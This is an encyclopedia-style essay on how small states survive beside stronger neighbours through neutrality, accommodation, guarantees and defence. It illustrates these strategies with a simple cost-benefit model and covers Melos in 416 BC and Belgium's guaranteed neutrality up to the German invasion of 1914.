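# Survival strategies of small states: neutrality, Finlandization and hedging

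## What a small state can do beside a much stronger one

In international relations, a small state is one that cannot secure itself by its own strength against the powers around it. Some have survived for centuries next to a neighbour that could have conquered them, and others have disappeared. Their governments have tried to argue their case, arm themselves, find protectors, stay out of other countries' wars, give way on some points, and keep good relations with several powers at once. Whichever of these it tries, a state that cannot win a war alone has to give its stronger neighbour reason to prefer leaving it independent.

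### Small states and their strategies

Scholars have never agreed on how small a small state must be. According to Thorhallsson (2018), in *Studying small states*, most work in political science and economics sets the limit at 10 or 15 million inhabitants, though some studies set it as low as one million. Wivel, Bailes and Archer (2014), in *Setting the scene*, see no reason why a country of 20 million should count as a great power and one of 18 million as a small state. They define a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship, unable on its own to change how that relationship works. By this definition, Romania is a small state in its relations with Russia but not in its relations with Moldova.

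For questions of survival, a small state is one that cannot defeat its strongest likely opponent alone, whatever its area or population. The dominant power is the much stronger state, or other actor, whose choices most affect the small state's survival. Population still matters, because a country with few people will struggle to field a large army or staff many embassies, but how it affects the country's safety depends on its neighbours.

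Balancing means arming, or allying with others, against the most threatening power. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, calls the first kind internal balancing and the second external. Bandwagoning means aligning with the threatening power, for safety or gain. The definition includes gain because Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that states often join the stronger side for what they hope to win, not out of fear. According to Vaicekauskaitė (2017), in *Security Strategies of Small States in a Changing World*, earlier writers expected small states to bandwagon when they are very weak, the threat is direct and close, and no ally is available. A small state also adds little to any coalition, so balancing may provoke its neighbour without doing much to stop it.

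Accommodation means meeting some of the dominant power's demands, without changing sides, in order to keep independence in other matters. Finlandization, named after Cold War Finland, is a disputed and usually pejorative term for accommodation that extends to a democracy's domestic politics and public speech. Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers and insuring against each without committing to either.

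Governments mix these strategies freely. A neutral state can arm heavily, and a state that accommodates one power can keep trading with that power's rival.

### Neutrality, and what the law asks of a neutral

Neutrality is the legal position of a state that takes no part in a war between others, and it carries rights and duties. A government can adopt it for one war and drop it afterwards. Permanent neutrality is a commitment to stay neutral in all future wars, which also limits alliances in peacetime. Neutralization is permanent neutrality settled by agreement among great powers, whether or not they promise to defend it.

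That last qualification departs from the older textbooks. Oppenheim's *International Law* (1912) made the promise part of the definition. The powers guarantee the state's independence, and in return the state never takes up arms except against an attack. But Oppenheim also had to account for the Congo Free State, which was permanently neutral from 1885 to 1908 without any guarantee, and he called its neutralization imperfect. A guarantee, in the broad sense, is an outside power's promise to respect, and sometimes to defend, a state's territory or neutrality. A power that has promised only respect has no obligation to help if another state invades.

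The weak state, in Oppenheim's account, enters such an arrangement to stay out of power politics and pursue its own prosperity. The great powers agree to it to preserve the balance among themselves, or to keep a buffer between their territories.

Non-alignment is a political stance of staying outside rival blocs, common among newly independent states during the Cold War. The United States Institute of Peace describes it as related to neutrality but technically distinct, and the two differed a good deal in practice. Most European neutrals of the Cold War belonged to one bloc's economic system and were neutral only in military matters, as Lottaz (2023) explains in *The Future of Neutrality*, while the non-aligned countries kept various ties to both blocs. A neutral government, unlike one that is only non-aligned, has also taken on duties that a belligerent can accuse it of breaking.

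Most of the treaty law on those duties dates from the Hague peace conference of 1907. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907) covers war on land, and the *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) covers war at sea. Under the land convention, neutral territory is inviolable. Belligerents may not move troops, munitions or supplies across it, and the neutral must not allow them to do so. If soldiers from either side enter anyway, the neutral must intern them as far from the fighting as possible. Switzerland had already done this in January 1871, when it disarmed more than 80,000 French troops who had taken refuge there and guarded them until the Franco-German War ended. Resisting an intruder by force is not a hostile act, so a neutral can fight at its own border and remain neutral.

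A weak neutral state may struggle to fulfil its duty to stop armies from crossing its territory. An army that crosses unhindered gains a military advantage, and its enemy then has grounds to complain or to march in as well. Kruizinga (2016) points out in *Neutrality* that even when governments took the law of neutrality most seriously, it was unsettled how much a state had to police its border.

A neutral government may not itself supply arms to a belligerent, but it has no duty to stop private firms from exporting them. If it does restrict such exports, it must apply the restriction impartially to both sides. It is less clear what counts as equal treatment. Wengler, in *The Meaning of Neutrality in Peacetime*, asks whether a neutral treats belligerents equally by giving its citizens the same freedom to sell to each, or only if each actually receives the same amount. The first reading favours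 the side that is better able to pay for the goods and ship them.

Some neutral states sell arms to neither side in a war. On 20 March 2026, three weeks after the United States and Israel began attacks on Iran, Switzerland decided not to authorise exports of war materiel to the United States during the conflict. It had already refused American requests to fly over its territory, according to AFP's *Swiss will not export war equipment to US during Mideast conflict* (2026).

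Read literally, the land convention applies only between states that have joined it, and only if all the belligerents have joined. But in *Neutrality* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) treats the codified rules as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they signed. The ministry also says that the law of neutrality covers wars between states but not civil wars, and that it does not stop a neutral state from supporting a military operation that the UN Security Council has authorised.

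For peacetime there is almost no treaty law at all, Lottaz notes, because the Hague rules suited states that chose neutrality one war at a time. The further duties of a permanent neutral follow from a piece of reasoning. If a state has promised to be neutral in every future war, it must not tie itself down now in ways that would make the promise impossible to keep. From this Wengler derives a short list of forbidden acts:

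- concluding a treaty of alliance;
- admitting foreign troops;
- buying arms in a way that makes the state dependent on the seller, or that invites a third state to attack.

Economic ties can raise the same worry. When Wengler wrote, in the years after the 1962 agreement on the neutrality of Laos, Switzerland and Austria were still hesitating to join the European Communities, partly because of this worry.

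A permanent neutral can receive a guarantee but cannot give one, since a guarantor may have to fight. Belgium, itself neutral, therefore signed the 1867 treaty neutralizing Luxembourg but did not join the collective guarantee. A permanent neutral can also keep an army and build fortresses for defence. Oppenheim considered Luxembourg an anomaly because it was allowed neither. An earlier list of a neutral's obligations from Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs included ensuring its own defence.

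The Swiss use the term "policy of neutrality" for everything a neutral state does beyond its legal duties to make its neutrality predictable and believable. This policy matters a good deal, because no legal text protects a neutral state if the great powers would rather it were not neutral. In Wengler's judgement, a declaration of neutrality has practical effect only where it coincides with the great powers' interests.

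### An illustrative model

A small inequality shows how these strategies bear on the dominant power's interests. It is an illustration: the numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real quantities with any precision. Seizure pays if

**V − C − R > D**

V is the value of the territory to the strong power. C is what the strong power would lose by taking and holding the territory, and R is what it would lose from other states' reactions, from sanctions to war. D is what it can get without seizing the territory, for example through trade, transit or political deference. The left side is the net gain from conquest, and the right side is the gain from leaving the small state independent.

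Suppose V is 100, C is 50, R is 20 and D is 20. Conquest yields 30 and independence yields 20, so the stronger state gains more by seizing the small one. The table changes one term at a time.

| Case | V | C | R | D | Net gain from seizure | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Stronger defence | 100 | **65** | 20 | 20 | 15 | No |
| Guarantee | 100 | 50 | **35** | 20 | 15 | No |
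| Accommodation | 100 | 50 | 20 | **35** | 30 | No |
| Credible neutrality | **80** | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | No |

Defence works here even though the small state has no prospect of victory. At a C of 65, the strong power would still win and come out 15 ahead, but it does better by staying out. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages attack by making it unlikely to succeed at an acceptable cost. How much defence the small state needs depends on the other terms. With D at 20, it has to raise C to 60 before seizure stops being the better option for its neighbour. If it offered its neighbour nothing (D = 0), it would have to raise C to 80.

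A guarantee adds to R only to the extent that the strong power believes it. Suppose the guarantor's intervention would reduce an invader's payoff by 30. If the invader puts the chance of intervention at one in two, the guarantee adds 15 to R and seizure is no longer worthwhile. If, with the same treaty text, it puts the chance at one in four, the guarantee adds only 7.5, conquest yields 22.5, and it invades.

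Accommodation makes leaving a small state independent more attractive to a stronger one, without changing what the stronger state would gain from conquest. The small state gives up some of its freedom of action to achieve this, and if it gives up too much, it has little left to protect. Oppenheim described an extreme case, the protectorate, in which a weak state lets a strong one manage its more important foreign affairs and keeps only half its sovereignty. Outside Europe, he wrote, protectorates were in reality a first step towards annexation.

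Neutrality lowers V, the territory's value to a strong power. Part of that value comes from the harm a rival could do from the territory, so a strong power may want to seize a country it has little use for, simply to keep someone else out. If the small state can credibly keep out every foreign army, that part of the value disappears. The table uses an assumed value of 20 for this part. Unlike a concession to one neighbour, neutrality reassures rivals on both sides, since each loses its reason to seize the territory first.

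Neighbouring states accepted Swiss neutrality on the condition that Switzerland would protect each of them by resisting any attempt by another to dominate the country (Schindler 1998). A neutral state can make that promise only if it can keep armies out, which is why neutral states are so often armed. However, neutrality offers no protection against a neighbour that wants a neutral state's land, mines or transit routes for its own use.

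Because the terms add up, a small state need not rely on any one of them. In the starting example, C, R and D total 90, which is 10 less than the V of 100. Raising each by 4 would be enough.

The First World War offers some support for this way of thinking. Kruizinga concludes that neutrality survived the war only where both the neutral state's own population and the belligerents remained convinced that the benefits of neutrality outweighed those of belligerency. The model, however, has no term for the neutral state's population.

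The model omits a lot, including that its terms are guesses made within the strong power's government, which can be wrong. If the true C is 65 but the attacker's generals believe it is 50, the small state is invaded even though it armed enough. Its government cannot easily correct the error, because the generals know that every government in its position has a reason to exaggerate its defences.

A ruler whose ideology treats a territory as sacred or stolen may value it so highly that no harm the small state could inflict would deter an attack. Wivel and colleagues list ideology, religion, the personality of leaders, political institutions and the lessons that elites and voters have drawn from history as sources of conflict that a ranking of states by power cannot capture.

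The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but domestic politics matters in both. In the stronger state, the leader who gains from a conquest seldom suffers the losses. In the small state, a shaky government may align with a strong neighbour mainly to stay in office. A government may also choose neutrality for reasons that have little to do with deterrence. Lottaz recounts that Swiss leaders in the First World War stressed neutrality partly to hold together German and French speakers, whose sympathies lay with opposite sides.

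The inequality describes a single decision and leaves out time, which is the hardest omission to repair. Neighbours face each other for generations, and no court can hold a great power to last year's bargain. This is usually called a *commitment problem*, and *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book on how states respond to China's rise, builds on the idea to explain how states react to possible threats. A guarantor that meant its promise when it signed will reconsider on the day of the invasion whether keeping it is worth the losses. A dominant power that accepts 35 today can demand 50 later. Some concessions also lower C, as when a small state admits a foreign garrison to satisfy a demand. The Baltic states did this in 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed them the next year. If D rises to 35 but C falls from 50 to 30, conquest yields 50, and the advantage of seizure is larger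 than it was before the concession.

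## Melos and the appeal to justice, 416 BC

In the summer of 416 BC, Athenian envoys and the government of Melos, a small Aegean island, argued over almost every term of that inequality. Athens was the strongest naval power in Greece and ruled an empire of islands and coastal cities that paid it tribute. It had gone to war in 431 with Sparta, the strongest land power, and a peace signed in 421 was still formally in force. Melos had been founded by Spartan colonists and, unlike nearly all the other islands, had stayed out of the Athenian alliance.

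The Athenians landed with 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers. The historian Brian Bosworth, in the encyclopedia article *Athens and Melos*, puts the island's whole population at not much more than 3,000. Athens demanded that Melos become a tribute-paying ally. When Melos refused, the Athenians walled the city in and blockaded it by land and sea. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines and once brought in food. Melos surrendered unconditionally that winter, after reinforcements arrived from Athens and some people inside the city turned against its government. The Athenians killed the grown men they had captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 settlers to take over the land.

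This account comes from Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War* (book 5, chapters 84 to 116). Thucydides, an Athenian general then in exile, did not hear the negotiations and composed the dialogue himself. The nineteenth-century historian George Grote believed he invented it. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, thinks it likely that a similar exchange took place and that Thucydides learned the gist from the envoys or their generals. Either way, the dialogue is better evidence of how Greeks of the period reasoned about power than of what anyone said on Melos.

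### The exchange, argument by argument

The Melian magistrates heard the Athenian envoys in private rather than before the people. The envoys began by ruling out arguments from justice. They would not pretend that Athens had a right to its empire or that Melos had wronged it, and they expected the Melians to be equally frank. They said that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, invoked this line in 2026.

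Bosworth reads the Greek more narrowly, to mean that states settle a dispute by justice when they are under equal *compulsion* to settle, even if they are not equally strong. In 421 both Athens and Sparta badly needed peace, and they worked out terms that both could call fair. In 425, with Spartan soldiers trapped on an island, only Sparta needed peace, and Athens demanded territory that it had given up two decades earlier. A weak state can therefore get fair terms from a strong one that needs its cooperation, but Athens could take whatever it needed from Melos.

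The Athenian envoys had ruled out arguments about justice, so the Melians argued that fair dealing was in Athens' own interest. They said that any state may one day be in danger and want to plead for fair treatment, and that if Athens fell after behaving like this, others would take a terrible revenge. The envoys replied that they would run the risk. They said that a rival imperial power such as Sparta is less dangerous to those it defeats than subjects who overthrow their rulers.

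Later events partly supported both sides' arguments. In 405, with defeat close, the Athenians feared suffering what they had done to others, first among them the Melians. Sparta nevertheless spared Athens the next year, much as the Athenian envoys had expected. But even if the Melian argument was true, it was weak in 416, because the penalty it described was uncertain and years away, and Athens would face it only after losing a war it did not expect to lose.

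The Melians next offered to stay neutral, as friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The envoys answered that Melian hostility would harm Athens less than Melian friendship, because Athens' subjects would take the friendship as a sign of weakness. Those subjects, they said, believed that states kept their independence because they were strong, and that Athens left them alone out of fear. An independent island was especially embarrassing to Athens, which claimed to rule the sea.

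This is why neutrality, which can protect a small state by reassuring rivals on both sides, did little for Melos. It would have helped if Athens had feared that Sparta would use the island's harbours, but the envoys never mention that fear. They worried that other islands would see Melos's unpunished refusal to pay and doubt that Athens would punish theirs. In the earlier model, this means that D, the strong power's payoff from leaving the small state independent, was negative. If D is −20 instead of 20, with the other starting values unchanged, the small state has to raise the cost of conquest to 100 instead of 60 before its neighbour prefers to stay out. Being harmless did not help Melos either, because an empire looks worse for tolerating defiance from a weaker state.

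The Athenians' belief that an independent Melos endangered their empire decided the island's fate, but they may have overrated the danger. Athens had lived with an independent Melos for decades, and the rebels at Mytilene in 428 and at Scione in 423 had put their hopes in Spartan help. Making an example of Melos also did not hold the empire together for long. Revolts broke out across it within a few years, after an Athenian expedition to Sicily ended in disaster.

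The Melians again appealed to Athens' interest, arguing that if it attacked a neutral, every other neutral would expect to be next and become an enemy. The Athenian envoys said they were not alarmed, because the mainland states were free and in no hurry to take precautions. The people likely to act rashly, they said, were islanders and resentful subjects. Thucydides' narrative supports them on this point. During the siege, Corinth was fighting Athens over private quarrels, but the rest of the Peloponnesians stayed quiet.

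The Melians' remaining arguments rested on honour, hope and the gods. They said it would be cowardly to submit without trying everything, that fortune sometimes evens out numbers, and that the gods might favour just men against unjust ones. The envoys replied that hope was a comfort only for those with resources to spare, and that they believed gods, like men, rule wherever they can. The Melians had more reason to hope they could hold out than the envoys suggested. *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue* (James, 2024) points out that an Athenian force had failed to take the island ten years earlier, and that this one needed months, reinforcements and help from inside. But a besieged city that cannot feed itself needs someone to end the siege, and only Sparta could have done that.

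The Melians argued that Sparta would come to their aid because it would be ashamed to abandon its own colonists and would lose its friends' confidence if it did. They added that Melos was close to the Peloponnese, that ships could slip past the Athenians in so wide a sea, and that Sparta could attack Athenian territory instead. The Athenian envoys replied that no people was more inclined than the Spartans to consider what suited them honourable and what benefited them just. They said that a potential ally looks at the strength of those asking for help, not their goodwill, and that Sparta was unlikely to send troops to an island while Athens controlled the sea.

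The Melians could have checked their hope of Spartan help against recent experience. A Spartan fleet sent to help Mytilene was still on its way when the city fell, and it then turned for home. At Scione the Spartan general Brasidas had praised the rebels as true friends of Sparta and then taken most of his troops off on another campaign. The peace of 421 left the city to Athens, which killed its men and enslaved its women and children. Sparta would also have had to break that peace to help Melos, and it was unwilling to do so even for its own sake. During the siege, Athenian raiders based at Pylos, on Sparta's own coast, took so much plunder that Sparta invited anyone who wished to raid the Athenians in return, but it still did not renounce the treaty.

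### Whether submission would have been safer

The envoys offered to let Melos keep its land if it paid tribute as an ally. The Melians called this slavery. Their worry was reasonable, since the envoys refused to discuss what life under Athens would be like, and nothing could have stopped Athens from demanding more later. The best guide to what Melos could have expected is how Athens treated other cities that had resisted it.

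| City | What the city did | What Athens did |
|---|---|---|
| Carystus, 470s | Fought to stay out of the Athenian league, then came to terms | Made it a member |
| Samos, 439 | Revolted and surrendered after a siege | Took its fleet and hostages, and had its walls pulled down |
| Mytilene, 427 | Revolted and surrendered | Voted to kill all the men, reversed the vote, executed over 1,000 |
| Mende, 423 | Revolted and fell almost at once | Let the citizens keep their property and constitution |
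| Scione, 421 | Revolted and held out for about two years | Killed the men, enslaved the women and children |
| Melos, 416–415 | Refused to join and held out for over six months | Killed the men, enslaved the women and children |

Even among cities that had taken up arms, those that gave in early mostly survived as communities. The table omits the many subjects that just paid tribute, because nothing comparable happened to them. Submission would almost certainly have been safer for most Melians. It would also have been temporary, although nobody could know that in 416. Athens lost the war twelve years later, and the surviving Melians returned to their island.

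Submission was less clearly the safer choice for the men who made the decision. Melos was an oligarchy, and Bosworth argues that its rulers had a personal stake in independence and kept the envoys from the assembly because some members would have favoured surrender. The besiegers later got help from inside the city, which is consistent with his argument but does not prove it.

### Whether Melos was neutral

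Thucydides says the Melians at first took no part in the war and became openly hostile only after the Athenians plundered their land. An Athenian force ravaged the island in 426. In 425 Athens put Melos on its list of tribute-payers, along with many other states it did not control, but Melos did not pay.

The evidence against Melian neutrality is an inscription found near Sparta that records gifts of silver from "the Melians" to the Spartan war fund. Some scholars date the gifts to about 427, before the raid, in which case Melos may have provoked it. The gifts could equally have been a response to the raid, and Bosworth thinks the inscription probably belongs to a much later period. The date is too uncertain for the inscription to settle whether Melos was neutral. Thucydides' Athenian envoys do not rely on any such offence, and mention only in passing that they could claim to have been wronged.

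The Melians' request to stay neutral had precedent. According to the historian Bauslaugh, respect for neutrals was a nearly constant feature of classical Greek warfare. But it was a custom with no treaty or guarantor behind it, so it protected a neutral only as long as the belligerents found it worth observing.

### Readings of the dialogue

Many scholars of international relations treat the dialogue as an early statement of realism, the view that states pursue power and interest and that morality does little to constrain them. Crane (1998), in *Thucydides and the Ancient Simplicity*, describes how American realists after 1945 claimed Thucydides as the first of their school. But the envoys speak the famous lines, and Thucydides does not endorse them in his own voice. Crane also notes that Thucydides disapproves of people who violated traditional values during the civil war at Corcyra.

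Other readers see a warning about Athenian arrogance. Right after the killings on Melos, Thucydides turns to the Sicilian expedition, in which the Athenians risked a great fleet on distant hopes and lost it. James adds that the envoys' advice is offensive because of who gives it, and borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A kidnapper tells a child's parents that children belong with their parents, that he will not return theirs unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A police officer could decently make the same argument, but the kidnapper created the situation he is describing. The Athenians likewise treat their invasion as a law of nature, as if only the Melians had a choice. They were also hypocrites, since they had boasted for decades of fighting Persia against enormous odds.

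Bosworth thinks that the dialogue is mainly about the Melians' misjudgement. In his view, the assembly in Athens had already decided on the expedition, and the envoys were bluntly trying to get a surrender before anyone died. Bosworth points to places where Thucydides gives his own opinion. Thucydides criticises cities that revolted because they trusted their wishes over the evidence of Athenian strength, and he praises an Athenian commander, Phrynichus, for retreating from a larger fleet. He also laments the massacre at Mycalessus, a town that could have done nothing to prevent it, but he writes no such lament for Melos. James replies that the envoys never present themselves as messengers with no power to change the decision. They say "we" throughout and defend the whole empire.

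Judging the attack separately from the decision to resist it removes much of this disagreement. The attack can be indefensible and resistance still a bad decision. James's case against the Athenian envoys is convincing, but it would not have supplied the besieged city with food. Bosworth has the better argument about what Melos should have done once an army was on its soil.

### When an appeal to justice works

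An appeal to justice works on a strong state when others who hear it can punish that state for ignoring it. They may be third parties, such as allies or rival powers, or the strong state's own people. The appeal rarely works by changing the strong state's mind about what is right.

Sparta's decision for war in 432 shows how a third party matters. Its allies, led by Corinth, complained that Athens was wronging them. King Archidamus wanted to negotiate first, but the official Sthenelaidas demanded immediate war in almost entirely moral language, and the Spartans voted with him. In Crane's reading, the moral argument was compelling because Sparta depended on these allies, who wanted action in return for their loyalty. The Melians hoped for the same effect when they warned that Sparta would lose its friends' confidence by abandoning them. But Melos had no contingent to withdraw from the Spartan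 alliance, and Thucydides mentions no ally that threatened to leave on its behalf.

The day after voting to kill all the men of Mytilene, the Athenian assembly met again because many citizens were having second thoughts about so cruel a decree. Diodotus then helped win the vote for mercy by appealing to Athens' interest, arguing that if surrender saved nobody, the next rebels would fight to the end. The Melians never addressed the assembly. They pleaded with envoys sent by generals who had orders to take the island and, as Thomas Hobbes observed in 1629, probably had no power to refer the justice of the case back to Athens.

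The audience also has to react in time, and the strong state has to expect the reaction before it acts. Greeks condemned Athens for its treatment of Melos throughout the following century, but this came too late to help the Melians. Crane recounts that in the early months of the First World War, the University of Toronto staged a reading of the dialogue with the Germans as the Athenians, the Belgians as the Melians and the British as the Spartans. The casting was unfair to the British, who had gone to war, and public outrage over Belgium had helped bring them in.

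## Belgium's guaranteed neutrality and its violation in 1914 and 1940

From 1839, all five of Europe's great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, whereas Melos had no guarantor when it asked to stay neutral. Germany, which had succeeded Prussia as a guarantor, still invaded Belgium in 1914. It invaded again in 1940, when Belgium no longer had a neutrality treaty and was relying on a neutrality policy it had chosen itself.

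### Why the powers made Belgium neutral

After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers joined the Belgian provinces to the Dutch ones in a single kingdom, as a barrier against France. The Belgians revolted in 1830. The powers did not want to fight to restore Dutch rule, but they did not want France to absorb the new state. At a conference in London in January 1831, they settled on permanent neutrality for Belgium, so that no rival power would control it.

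The Belgians had little say in their neutrality. Their National Congress rejected the plan in February 1831 and accepted it only in July, as part of a package of eighteen articles (Anckaer, *Dangerous Opportunities*, 2014). Some members feared that the guarantors would meddle in Belgian trade, while supporters pointed out that a neutral Belgium could still keep an army. The Dutch king refused the package, invaded in August and routed the Belgians in ten days, but withdrew when a French army marched in. The powers responded with twenty-four articles that were worse for Belgium. The Dutch refused these terms until 1839, when Belgium had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg.

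Under Article VII of the 1839 settlement, Belgium "shall form an independent and perpetually neutral State" and must observe that neutrality towards all other states. The translation is from Hansard (1914), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The guarantee is in a separate treaty signed the same day, in which Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia placed all the articles "under the guarantee of their said Majesties". Those words do not mention armies or define a violation.

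### What a guarantor had to do

Anckaer writes that the powers deliberately kept the guarantee vague, partly to avoid binding themselves in all future circumstances. This left room for a long dispute over whether the guarantee was *several*, meaning that each power was bound separately and had to act even if another did not, or *collective*, meaning that the powers had to act only together.

The collective guarantee was flawed because Belgium's most likely invaders, France and Prussia, were both guarantors, and an invader would not join an action against itself. On a strict reading, an invasion by either one would release the other guarantors from their duty to enforce the treaty.

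Luxembourg's neutrality was guaranteed in 1867. The treaty called the guarantee "collective", and British ministers told Parliament that Britain would not have to act alone. In May of that year, the Spectator's *The "Collective Guarantee"* complained that the government had made the promise without sincerely intending to enforce it. Sir Henry Bulwer, a diplomat and member of Parliament, thought Belgium's position was much stronger. Hansard records that he told the Commons in July 1870 that each power had bound itself to Belgium individually, so the others remained bound even if several defaulted.

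In a debate on 10 August 1870, recorded in Hansard, Prime Minister William Gladstone denied that a guarantee binds every party to it regardless of the party's position when the time comes to act. This view is reasonable for a guarantor, which may be losing another war or facing several enemies at once. But it is alarming for the guaranteed state, which cannot know in advance how far it can rely on the promise.

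### The treaties of 1870

Gladstone was defending a new arrangement. France had gone to war with Prussia and its North German allies in July 1870. Days later *The Times* published a draft treaty, which the Prussian chancellor Otto von Bismarck had leaked, under which Prussia would help France acquire Belgium. On 30 July the British government proposed identical treaties to both belligerents. Prussia signed on 9 August and France on 11 August.

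Each belligerent declared, in terms printed in the London Gazette, that it would respect Belgian neutrality as long as its enemy did. If either one's army entered Belgium, Britain would use its own army and navy to help the other defend the country, but it did not have to take part in the war beyond Belgium's borders. The treaties would lapse twelve months after peace, and Belgium would then depend on the 1839 guarantee alone again.

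Ralph Bernal Osborne, a member of Parliament, called the new treaty diplomatic folly. He argued that it was unnecessary if the 1839 treaty was worth anything, and that Britain could not fight a small war inside Belgium while ignoring the large one next door. He also asked what would happen if both belligerents marched in. Gladstone replied that under the old treaty Britain might have had to fight alone against any combination of powers, whereas now it was sure of a strong ally. His only answer to the risk of a joint invasion was that he trusted the two signatories.

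The arrangement was clever because it gave Britain an ally. Whoever invaded Belgium would already be at war with a country that had every reason to help Britain, so enforcement no longer depended on agreement among five governments. Each belligerent also knew exactly what would bring Britain into the war.

Neither army marched through Belgium, although the decisive battle, at Sedan, trapped a French army only about ten kilometres from the border. The treaties were part of the reason, but a moderate threat was enough because neither side badly needed Belgian territory. Prussia was winning without it, and a French army in retreat had little to gain by adding Britain to its enemies.

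| | Belgium, 1839 | Luxembourg, 1867 | Belgium, 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a guarantor have to act alone? | Disputed | No, in the British view | Britain had to act with the other belligerent |
| Did the text promise armed force? | No | No | Yes |
| How long did it last? | No end date | No end date | The war and twelve months after |
| What happened when war came? | Germany invaded in 1914 and Britain declared war | Germany occupied it in 1914 and no guarantor went to war on its account | Both armies stayed out |

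### The German plan and the Belgian refusal

By 1914 Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its general staff planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia had fully mobilised. Because France had fortified its border with Germany, the strongest German armies were to go around the fortresses, through Belgium. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the approach, had intended to cross a strip of the Netherlands as well. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped the Dutch route, which left a narrow passage past the Belgian fortress city of Liège. In 1913 the staff also stopped preparing its alternative plan to attack mainly Russia.

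Belgium's neutrality offered little protection against such a plan, because Germany wanted the route for its own army. The guarantee also deterred less than it might have, because German generals expected a short war. Moltke thought Britain would probably fight over Belgium and went ahead anyway. Britain could immediately send only about 100,000 men, and a naval blockade would take far longer than six weeks to hurt Germany.

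Neutrality also made it hard for Belgium to plan its defence with other countries. According to 1914-1918-Online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Belgium)* (2019), Belgian officers held secret talks with the British in 1906 and 1912 but could make no firm commitments, and the Germans found out. In 1912 the British attaché said that British troops would have landed during the previous year's crisis even without an invitation, and the Belgians objected that they would have to consent first. According to an article from the Liberal Democrat History Group (2014), Belgian ministers suspected that their rescuers might care more about their own safety than Belgium's.

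On 31 July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality if the other did. France said yes, but Germany declined to answer. At seven in the evening on 2 August, the German minister in Brussels delivered an ultimatum that gave Belgium twelve hours to reply. The Belgian Government's *Miscellaneous. No. 12 (1914)* (1914), a collection of its diplomatic papers, contains the text. Germany claimed to have reliable information that French forces were about to march through Belgium, and said it had to act first. If Belgium let German troops pass, Germany would pay cash for supplies, leave once peace came, and guarantee the kingdom's independence and possessions. If Belgium resisted, even by destroying a railway tunnel, Germany would treat it as an enemy and settle the two countries' future relations by force of arms.

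Moltke had drafted the ultimatum on 26 July (De Schaepdrijver, *Belgium*, 2018), a week before the supposed French threat that it cited. The German minister came back at half past one in the morning to report that French airships had dropped bombs and a French patrol had crossed the border. When a Belgian official asked where this had happened, the minister said it was in Germany, and the official replied that he could not see the purpose of the visit.

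The Belgian government rejected the German terms at seven in the morning on 3 August. It pointed out that France had promised two days earlier to respect Belgian neutrality, and said that Belgium would resist a French invasion too. Accepting the terms, it said, would "sacrifice the honour of the nation and betray their duty towards Europe". The government also had practical reasons to refuse. Letting the Germans through would have given France grounds to attack, and Germany was offering to guarantee Belgian independence while breaking the guarantee that Prussia had signed in 1839.

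King Albert at first asked George V only for diplomatic intervention, and the cabinet decided that Belgium did not need military help until an act of war had occurred. After German troops crossed the border at Gemmenich on 4 August, Belgium appealed to Britain, France and Russia as guarantors and said it would defend its own fortresses. In Berlin the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to parliament that the invasion violated international law, and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had reached its military goal. Britain demanded that Germany respect Belgian neutrality, received no satisfactory answer, and went to war at eleven that night.

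### Liège and the retreat

Belgium had mobilised 234,000 men, of whom about 117,500 belonged to the field army. The three German armies on the northern wing, most of which had to pass through Belgium, numbered roughly 750,000 men. An advance force of some 60,000 attacked Liège first. The city and its ring of forts held out until 16 August, and De Schaepdrijver writes that the siege took eleven days instead of the planned two.

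The siege of Liège may have delayed the Germans by only a few days, or hardly at all, because their main armies were still assembling for most of it and did not begin their general advance until about 18 August. The Belgian army probably helped France more afterwards, when it withdrew to Antwerp and made sorties against German supply lines. These forced Germany to keep troops near the city during the battle of the Marne in September, when the French and British stopped the German march on Paris. Antwerp fell in October, and the Belgians retreated to the river Yser, flooded the land in front of them, and held a corner of the country for the rest of the war.

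In 1914 the Belgians fought mostly alone. Neither France nor Britain had planned a major effort in the areas where the Belgian army was, and apart from a small British force at Antwerp, Belgian and Allied troops did not fight side by side until the Battle of the Yser. Without joint planning, the guarantors' help reached Belgium too late to keep the Germans out.

### Why Britain fought

In 1914 the British cabinet still held to the flexible reading of the guarantee that Gladstone had adopted in 1870. On 29 July it concluded that defending Belgium was more a matter of policy than of legal obligation, and it left open whether Britain would oppose a German invasion. On 2 August ministers agreed that a "substantial" violation would compel Britain to act, which suggests that they might have tolerated a march through one corner of the country.

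Grey's main concern was the balance of power. In his speech of 3 August, he asked members to approach the crisis from the standpoint of British interests and warned that all of western Europe opposite Britain could fall under one power (Hansard, 1914). Other ministers had similar concerns. Young, in *Emotions and the British Government's Decision for War in 1914*, quotes one who believed that Britain could not tolerate a German fleet in the Channel. The cabinet promised France naval protection there on 2 August, before Germany's ultimatum to Belgium.

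But many Liberal ministers did not accept that argument as a reason for war. According to UK Parliament's *Cabinet Notes of David Lloyd George*, the cabinet had no majority at the start of August for declaring war even if Germany attacked France. The Conservative leaders then wrote to offer their support for a war. The Conversation's *More than spectators* describes how the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, could now warn colleagues that if they broke up the government, a pro-war one would replace it. Germany then invaded Belgium, and Young argues that rising anger at Germany's behaviour helped move ministers from their position of 29 July to war six days later. Only two cabinet members resigned for good.

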